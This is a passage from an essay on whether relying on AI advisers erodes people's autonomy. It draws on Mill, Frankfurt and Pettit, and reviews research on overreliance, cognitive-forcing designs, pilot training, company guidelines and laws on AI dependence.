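According to hedonism, the simplest theory of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. By this standard, Ruth has lost nothing if she enjoys her life as much as before. The same is true of the wearer if she still has experiences, which Scott Alexander expected but could not be certain of.

Other theories hold that a person's life goes well if they get what they want. On these theories, whether Ruth loses anything depends on what she wants. A commenter on the story points out that a person may want to solve a Sudoku puzzle, not just to have a completed one. Another says he could play better chess by asking a computer for every move, but it would be boring, cheating or both. If Ruth only wants her tenants treated fairly, the assistant gives her all she wants, but perfect letters can't make her a good judge of people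 if that is what she wants to be.

These theories are harder to defend when the advice also changes what people want. Suppose Ruth has ten aims and achieves six of them. An adviser could help her achieve two more, or it could persuade her to stop caring about the four she hasn't achieved. In the first case she achieves eight out of ten, and in the second she achieves six out of six. The second outcome is better according to a theory that counts only the share of desires satisfied, even though the adviser did nothing for her except lower her ambitions. Defenders of the theory could restrict the count to the desires she would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly, but they would then have to say which influences on her thinking are acceptable.

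A third group of theories lists things that are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. If running one's own life is on the list, Ruth has lost some of that good, though her tenants' gratitude or a shorter working day might make up for the loss.

Krook says no reward can adequately compensate for the loss of autonomy. His example is American slave owners, who falsely claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot truly be happy. But if so, they have lost happiness as well as freedom, and the example can't show whether losing autonomy is bad for someone who really is content. Enslaved people also had not chosen slavery and were not free to leave.

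### Mill on making one's own choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill gives three reasons why people shouldn't simply follow custom, even though it is evidence of what has worked for others. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right for them but not suit someone else. And even if a custom is good and suits a person, following it merely because it is the custom doesn't develop their abilities.

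Only the third reason applies to the earring, since its advice is never wrong and suits the wearer exactly. Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice: "The mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used." Someone who plans his own life has to observe, foresee, gather what he needs to decide, and then hold to the decision, whereas someone who lets others plan it needs only the "ape-like" ability to imitate. Mill accepts that the imitator might be guided well and kept from harm, but asks what he would then be worth as a human being. He adds that it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own time with automatons that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers.

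Mill also says that individuality is an ingredient of happiness. If that is true of the wearer, an adviser that wanted her to be as happy as possible would sometimes tell her to decide for herself, and "take me off" may be that advice. But then the story's happy wearers lack something that would make them happier. If they lack nothing, Mill's remaining claim is that a developed person is worth more than an equally happy undeveloped one. He doesn't expect this to persuade everyone, and goes on to argue that developed people are useful to others because they discover new truths and start new practices. That argument concerns consequences, so it would fail if the earring could make the discoveries too.

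He has much less reason to object to limited help. He writes that nobody thinks people should copy others in everything or ignore everything others have learned, so the disagreement is about degree. One reader of Scott Alexander's story planned to wear the earring for a day or two a week, and to take it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for. That reader would have practised making his own decisions on the other days and kept checking the advice. Ruth's request in spring to make a letter less stiff is closer to this plan than to wearing the earring all the time.

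In his last chapter, Mill holds that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the liberty that is the reason for respecting his choices. The earring isn't slavery, since anyone may take it off. But a right to stop is useful only to someone who can still consider stopping, and the wearer gradually loses that ability. By winter, Ruth can still refuse any letter, but she seldom reads enough of one to want to refuse it.

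### Motives of one's own

Many philosophers think autonomy depends on how a person relates to her own motives, so she can take a good deal of advice and still be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes Harry Frankfurt's influential version of this view. A *first-order* desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order* desire is about another desire, such as wanting not to be moved by the wish to smoke. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely if she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Ruth wants to send the assistant's letter without reading it. On Frankfurt's view, she does so freely if she has thought about this habit and endorses it, but not if she keeps wishing she would stop.

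Gerald Dworkin once held a similar view of autonomy but later dropped the requirement that people identify with their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he came to require, among other things, the *capacity* to ask whether one identifies with them. Ruth has that capacity even in a busy week when she doesn't use it. The wearer presumably loses it along with her neocortex, unless the earring is now doing her thinking. On Dworkin's view, people can therefore follow good advice and remain autonomous as long as they can still question the arrangement.

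Delegating can be a way to exercise agency. A man who hires an accountant and spends the free evenings with his children is still running his own life. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, finds nothing in the usual conceptions of autonomy that stops people from binding themselves to obligations after critical reflection. Some philosophers disagree and require *substantive independence*, which a person lacks if she lives under someone else's command, however freely she chose it. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. A nun wouldn't qualify, even if she took her vow of obedience after years of thought.

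Frankfurt's test works less well if the adviser has shaped the endorsement. Suppose that for a year, whenever Ruth hesitated, her assistant mentioned that efficient people delegate. She now endorses her habit of delegating, but the endorsement and the habit come from the same source. Asking whether she endorses her endorsement raises the same problem again. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to this regress. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, still rely on how a person's desires fit together, while procedural accounts, such as those of John Christman and Alfred Mele, add conditions on how she came to have or endorse them.

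A commenter on the earring story invented "Consequence Glasses" with a dial, which are a harder case for both. When the wearer turns the dial up, good choices become attractive. Salad tastes amazing, honest business partners look well dressed, and people who propose bad career moves have annoying voices. Nobody tells the wearer what to do, and he sets the dial himself. He passes Frankfurt's test easily, and he knows how the glasses work, so the process isn't hidden from him. But after the first turn, the glasses are already changing what attracts him when he decides whether to turn the dial again.

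If the man who has never worn the glasses were asked to accept the whole series of changes they would bring, and said no, that wouldn't prove the glasses harm him. People often approve of a change only afterwards, as many parents do with having children.

Designers of real assistants face a small version of this problem. *LLAMAPIE* (2025) describes a prototype that listens to conversations and whispers one to three words into the user's ear, unprompted. One of its principles is that help should advance the user's interests "in the user's opinion". This sensibly guards against paternalism, but an assistant that had changed the user's opinion could also satisfy it. For the same reason, people's approval is weak evidence that an assistant serves their interests, as the ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues suggest.

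### An adviser that might change

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is free if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in her choices. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. Oberman's measure of power comes from this tradition.

The owner of an assistant that only talks has no such power over someone who can easily ignore the assistant. But as Ruth loses the ability to do without it, the owner gains that power over her. On Pettit's account she is then less free, even if the advice stays excellent for the rest of her life.

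Pettit's account fits Ruth better than it fits the story, because the earring has no owner and never changes. If the earring has a will of its own, the wearer lives at the mercy of a kind master. If it just follows a fixed rule, like a thermometer, she is vulnerable but nobody dominates her.

Pettit's account also leads to different remedies from Mill's. A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on her surgeon, but she chose him, and courts and licensing boards can hold him to account. If Ruth's assistant were under equally strong controls, Pettit would have much less to object to, even if Ruth never wrote another letter herself. Mill would still object that she had stopped using her judgment.

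Critics of Pettit think unused power is bad only because somebody may use it. His defenders answer that people at another's mercy are that person's inferiors, and tend to flatter the powerful and censor themselves. Ruth has no need to flatter her assistant, but she might feel pressure to flatter its owner or censor herself, for instance if she worried that she could lose the service by complaining.

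### When depending on others is normal

The ideal of a person who needs nobody has long had critics, many of them feminist philosophers. On *relational* accounts of autonomy, people learn to govern themselves from parents, teachers and friends, and they continue to need other people to do it well. On this view, dependence is normal, and what matters is whether a relationship strengthens or weakens a person's ability to run her life.

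Suppose Nadia has a brain injury that makes it hard for her to plan a day or begin a task. An AI assistant tells her through an earpiece what comes next, so she can live in her own flat instead of a care home. She chooses her friends, her meals and her work. Taking the assistant away to protect her independence would destroy most of it. Even by Mill's standard she gains, because she now has many more choices to make.

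Nadia's case shows a problem with measuring people by what they can do once the advice is gone. She would do badly on that test, but she would have done just as badly before she had the assistant, so her score is no sign of decline. For her, it makes more sense to measure what she can do with help she can count on. The arrangement may still be unsafe, because she has more to lose than Ruth if the company doubles its price or closes. Pettit's concern therefore applies especially to her, which is a reason to secure her access rather than ration the help.

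Relational accounts approve of only some kinds of dependence. Paul Benson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, thinks autonomy requires people to trust their own ability to decide. An assistant that quietly improves everything Ruth writes could damage that trust even as her results get better. It might support that trust by asking "What matters most to you here?", which Sharma and colleagues give as an example of a reply that returns people to their own values. Ruth and a colleague also depend on each other, since he asks for her opinion too and sometimes changes his mind because of it. If the assistant never needs her judgment, she may get better advice from it and still feel that her own views matter less.

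### If only the risk matters

These accounts give two different reasons for concern. Mill thinks that leaving one's abilities unused is bad in itself, and Pettit thinks the same of being in another's power. Dependence can also be bad only because the adviser may fail, change or begin to serve someone else. Suppose that a year of Ruth's life has the following value, in invented units:

| | Advice stays good | Advice fails |
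|---|---|---|
| **Relies on it completely** | 10 | 3 |
| **Uses it but stays in practice** | 9 | 8 |
| **Uses no advice** | 8 | 8 |

If only these results matter, she should rely on the assistant completely as long as the chance of failure is below one in six. If staying able to judge for herself is also worth 0.5 a year in itself, the threshold drops to one in twelve. If it is worth more than 1 a year, she should stay in practice even if the assistant can never fail.

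Someone who cares only about risk must therefore accept that a guaranteed earring would be harmless, at least if the wearer survives. They must also reject Krook's claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy, and they can't object to Ruth forgetting how to soften a letter if she will never need to do it alone.

Much of the concern remains, because no real adviser is guaranteed to give good advice. That risk is enough to justify keeping a way to stop relying on an assistant, limiting what its owner can do with it, and taking more care where a failure would be hard to reverse. But it doesn't require everyone to stay in practice. An office with twenty housing officers might cope with an outage if three of them could still work unaided. On Mill's view, the other seventeen would still have lost something that their colleagues' practice couldn't restore.

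Judgment about aims is harder to leave to a few people, because if Ruth's view of what a good landlord owes a tenant gradually changes, there are no errors to count. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) considers giving AI the task of improving people's well-being, on the assumption that well-being includes whatever is worth having in agency and autonomy. It warns that steering by AI on a large scale could inhibit the decentralized learning through which people find out what is true. If many people try different ways of living and compare the results, they have some chance of noticing that an adviser has the wrong idea of a good life. They lose much of that chance if the same adviser has guided all of them. So even someone who doesn't value independent judgment for its own sake has a reason to want it to be widespread.

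## What helps people keep their independence

A remedy that works at one step of the chain may not help at another. For instance, a pop-up that makes Ruth read a letter more carefully gives her no practice at writing one.

### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a decision so that people have to think while making it. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes doctors pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the meals.

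In two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the three forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it.

| Picked the right ingredient (%) | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

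People followed wrong advice 64 percent of the time when it appeared immediately and 48 percent with the three forcing designs. Those designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Forcing barely changed people's accuracy across all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the table implies that when it was right, people were right about 72 percent of the time with immediate advice and 67 percent with forcing. Forcing apparently led them to reject some good advice along with the bad. If the AI had been right on 90 percent of the meals and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered their accuracy by two or three points. These rough estimates suggest that forcing helps less as advice gets better.

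Experiments with language models have run into the same problem. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult questions alone, saw a model's advice and answered again. Adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain passages and leaving the answer implicit all reduced overreliance, but generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the advice. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) calls this the most direct evidence so far that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

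Forcing sometimes fails. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs, tested on 373 participants, did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar difference. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy such thinking, but only from 3 to 6 percent among the others, an increase that was not statistically significant. Forcing may therefore help least the people who are most inclined to let an assistant think for them.

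What people are made to think about also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those who only looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who only answered what-if questions accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than having no prompt. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful.

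Making checks easier may work better than making people pause. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If every figure in Ruth's letters were linked to the right page of the tenant's file, a check might take ten seconds instead of two minutes. If one answer in 200 were wrong, she would then spend about 33 minutes checking for each error she found, instead of 400, so checking would be worthwhile even for errors that lose her only an hour.

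In a study by Kim and colleagues, described in *Is That Clear?* (2026), links to sources helped people reject wrong answers but could make them less willing to ask follow-up questions.

### Time, annoyance and workarounds

Thinking before using AI helps only if people have time for it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked them to write an essay defending a choice. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time and some not at all. People who began alone wrote better essays when they had 30 minutes, but those who had the chatbot from the start did better when they had 10. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they could not have used those ratings to tell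 which arrangement suited them.

If Ruth has to handle 200 proposals a day, a rule that she must think first could make her decisions worse. For the rule to help, her employer would also have to give her fewer proposals.

Making people work harder for an AI's help can take so much effort that they would do better without it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six deliberately awkward ones. One of the six answered only with questions. Another required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many, and a third showed its answer only while the user held down four keys.

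All six made people feel more strongly that the writing was theirs, but also took longer on average than writing alone. The chatbot that only asked questions came closest to unaided writing. People rated their ownership of the text at about 4.3 out of 5 with it, 4.7 when writing alone, and 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot. They later recalled 78 percent of what they had written with it, 88 percent of what they had written alone, and 38 percent of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot. For paragraphs this short, people who wanted to stay involved could just as well have written alone. A longer task might give a different result, since questions could help people who don't know where to begin.

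Some participants got around the restrictions. One padded his prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in text the model had written earlier. If Ruth had to enter her own decision in a box first, she could get around that too by typing "ok" every time.

The evidence that people dislike forcing designs is weaker than its reputation. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found these designs significantly more complex, but liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences were not significant. However, people who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. As with flattery, a company that kept whichever design got the best ratings could easily discard the one that protected people.

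A gentler approach is to change how people see the AI. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely on an AI less when told that it may have values of its own. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but people may also ignore the AI's good suggestions.

### Showing both sides of a judgment call

Catching errors can't protect a person's judgment when a question has no right answer. In Anthropic's trial, the agent argued for one defensible option and the analysts usually chose it. An assistant could instead make the best case for each option. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) mentions a related approach called *evaluative AI*, in which the system helps people weigh the evidence for themselves. If Ruth is considering an eviction, the assistant would set out the reasons for and against it without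 recommending either.

This gives Ruth more to read, and she still has to make the decision. The assistant also keeps some influence, because it chooses which options to discuss. If the evidence clearly favours one option, giving both equal space would mislead her.

Companies have begun to measure how politically balanced their AI models are. Fortune (2025) reports Anthropic's own test of "even-handedness", in which its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, xAI's Grok 4 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. Newer models have since replaced these, and the test covers only what the models write. To find out whether balance protects readers, researchers could repeat Anthropic's trial with analysts, using an agent that argues for both options but still mentions one first. Balance would have protected the analysts if they no longer chose the first-mentioned option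 much more than half the time.

People could also record how the advice changed their minds. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) describes a university course in which students think about a problem alone, test their arguments on a chatbot, then report what changed in their thinking. Each assignment reserved about five points for how well the student used the AI. In Ruth's office, a note in the file might read: "I would have asked for £80 a month. The assistant suggested £120, and I chose £100 because he starts a job in May." Anthropic's analysts often used the agent's arguments without crediting it, and a note like this would at least make the agent's influence visible. But somebody has to write and read the notes, and people can invent a first opinion after they have seen the advice.

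### Practising without the advice

None of these designs guarantees that Ruth could do her job during an outage. Airlines have faced this problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying and pilots must be able to take over. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* traces official concern about declining manual skills to an alert that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2013 and updated in 2017. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines fuller guidance on manual flying, managing automated systems and monitoring.

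bLizZuE's *AC 120-123*, a post on a pilots' forum, quotes the FAA's central advice, which is not mandatory. Airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically, for the whole departure and arrival, and potentially for the whole flight. Pilots should also practise with different combinations of automation, such as switching off the autopilot but keeping the flight director (a display that shows them where to steer), or switching off both.

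Ruth could practise in similar stages. In some cases, she might see the assistant's list of options but no recommendation, and in others only the tenant's file. Practising the whole task matters because she finds starting a case harder than wording the letter.

There is little direct evidence that such a schedule preserves skill. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or deciding what to do next. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse. If this carries over to housing, Ruth would keep her ability to write a clear letter longer than her ability to decide what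 it should say. But the researchers didn't assign some pilots to practise and others not to, so the study can't show whether the FAA's advice works.

Practice on real files also leads to more wrong decisions. In the illustration from the section on formal models, deciding one file in five alone instead of one in 20 raises Ruth's skill from 0.20 to 0.50. But if the assistant is right 85 percent of the time, the share of tenants' files decided correctly falls from 82 to 78 percent.

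Ruth can avoid most of those errors by writing down her own decision before she sees the assistant's, then sending the better one. Doing this for one in five of her 40 weekly files, at ten minutes each, would take 80 minutes a week. She would also see where the two decisions differed, which is harder for pilots to do in flight. Her employer would have to schedule the time, because otherwise she would probably skip the practice.

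### Assistants that support independence

People may need fewer of these defences if the assistant itself encourages them to think. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support human agency in six categories: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the simulated requests and score the replies.

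AI assistants at the time gave low to moderate support for people's independence. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently do better, so support may not increase automatically as AI improves.

The benchmark measures replies, and a reply that looks supportive may not affect the reader. An assistant could score well for encouraging learning by adding to every letter a short lesson that Ruth would skip. Bastani and colleagues' experiment with the hint-giving tutor is stronger evidence on this point, because they tested the students afterwards without the AI.

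Developers could use such tests in training. *Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans**, a talk based on research at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that training on people's short-term preferences may select features that seem good at first but harm users later. She reports signs that people seek more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. An alternative would add what people can later do alone to the assistant's score:

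score = immediate approval + *w* × later unaided performance

Suppose one version of Ruth's assistant writes her repayment plans and gets 9 out of 10 for approval, but months later she scores only 5 out of 10 when she works alone. Another version asks what she would do first. It gets 7 for approval, and she later scores 7 alone. The second version has the higher total if *w*, the weight on her later score relative to approval, is greater than 1.

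Users can rate an answer within seconds, but measuring how well they later perform takes months and requires withholding help. If a new version of an assistant raised unaided success from 70 to 75 percent, a developer would need unaided answers from about 640 people for each version to distinguish the rise from chance (at two standard errors). That is very few for a company with millions of users. It is harder to persuade people who came for help to take a test instead, and to choose tests that reflect what they want to be able to do. Nadia, who needs her assistant to plan a day, would gain nothing from one that kept checking whether she could manage without it.

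### What AI companies promise

Two leading developers have included such aims in the documents they use to guide their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. The test is whether the person would endorse that reliance after thinking about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they do. Claude may also give emotional support, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

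In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world relationships to its Model Spec, which tells models to support people's connections with others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Other sections forbid flattery and tell the assistant not to steer people towards an agenda of its own. The section on relationships would help a lonely user more than it would help Ruth, whose problem is lost practice.

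These documents are statements of intent, though some evidence suggests that training on written principles can change what a model does. Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved results on alignment tests very unlike the training material. Showing the model examples of good behaviour was often not enough alone. But better results on these tests don't mean that users become more independent. *HumanAgencyBench* and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed predate the January constitution, so neither can show whether it has worked.

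Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Frankfurt's, because an assistant can shape what a person endorses. Claude also usually sees one conversation at a time, so it can hardly tell whether she was once able to write the letter herself.

### What the law covers

Most laws that come close to this problem deal with deception, children or suicide.

| Law | Applies from | Deception or manipulation | Minors or people in crisis | Dependence |
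|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Yes | Exploiting vulnerability due to age or disability | Not in itself |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or later | No | No | Overreliance by people who oversee high-risk systems |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Users must know it is an AI | Suicide and self-harm | No |
| California companion law | January 2026 | Users must know it is an AI | Suicide, and extra rules for minors | Break reminders for minors |
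| China's Measures | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Emotional dependence on companion services |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Ruth's assistant gives honest advice, so the ban doesn't apply, however much she relies on it.

Article 14 comes closer because it names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of this tendency. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even once they apply, they may not reduce over-reliance much if warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

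Just Security describes American law as a fragmented set of state laws centred on child protection and suicide prevention, and argues that emotional dependency should count as a material risk at any age. New York and California require companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California requires similar reminders for minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

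China directly regulates dependence on AI. In September 2025, an influential Chinese safety framework listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the resulting rules. Providers may not excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependency or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They may not design a service to replace real social contact, and they must let users leave without trying to keep them talking.

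If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display pop-ups saying that the content comes from an AI, and reminders after every two consecutive hours of use. It may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or three cents per user for a service with a million users. The authorities can also suspend a service, which would probably worry a company much more.

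The Measures apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, question-and-answer services and educational tools, so they wouldn't cover Ruth's assistant. They may also miss some emotional dependence, since heavier users who discussed impersonal topics in Fang and colleagues' trial tended to be more dependent. None of these laws requires anyone to make sure Ruth stays in practice.

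### Who decides that someone relies too much?

Under a rule against excessive reliance, someone has to decide how much reliance is excessive. When the users are competent adults, one objection is that how much they rely on AI is nobody else's business. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, finds that American and Chinese rules differ on this. The laws in New York and California treat AI as a neutral tool, let users choose what kind of relationship to have with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The draft of China's Measures was based on the view that users are vulnerable and that the state should protect their real relationships.

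Mill's *On Liberty* supports something between the two. He considers a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks people should warn him and then let him choose. Dependence on AI is a risk at most, and it develops slowly enough to give people warnings. By this standard, a company may remind Ruth how long it has been since she wrote a letter herself, but it shouldn't refuse to write the next one. Warnings often don't change what people do, but for Mill that would be no reason to use force, because a person who understands a warning is still free to ignore it.

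The objection has much less force when other people bear the risk. Airlines ask pilots to do some flying by hand because passengers need someone in the cockpit who can land the aircraft. Tenants similarly have a stake in Ruth's judgment, and her employer may tell her how to do her job, so a rule that she must decide some files alone is hardly paternalistic, though a rule about the advice she takes on her own holidays would be.

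In private life, a company has to guess who relies too much on its assistant, and most of its guesses may be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users rely on the assistant in a way they would regret. Software that identifies 90 of them but also flags 5 percent of everybody else would flag 585 people, of whom only about 15 percent have the problem. A pop-up would annoy the other 495, but locking them out could harm them, particularly someone like Nadia, who uses her assistant all day.

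Identifying vulnerable users more accurately would require knowing more about them. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the Measures' standard for vulnerability as too simple and propose adding people's mental state. Mental state would be a better guide to the danger than age, because a lonely man of forty may need more protection than a cheerful woman of eighty. But a company would have to assess the mental state of everyone who talks to its chatbot, and some people would reasonably prefer the risk of dependence to that scrutiny.

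People can also set limits for themselves. In spring, while she still trusts her own judgment, Ruth could tell the assistant to ask for her decision before it comments on any eviction. Nobody would be overruling her, at least until winter, when she is busy and wants to turn the setting off. Being able to turn it off with one click would protect her very little, but being unable to turn it off would let her earlier self decide what is good for her now. A setting that takes a week to switch off would leave the choice with her and keep her from abandoning it over one bad afternoon, though it wouldn't hold if she wanted it off all winter.
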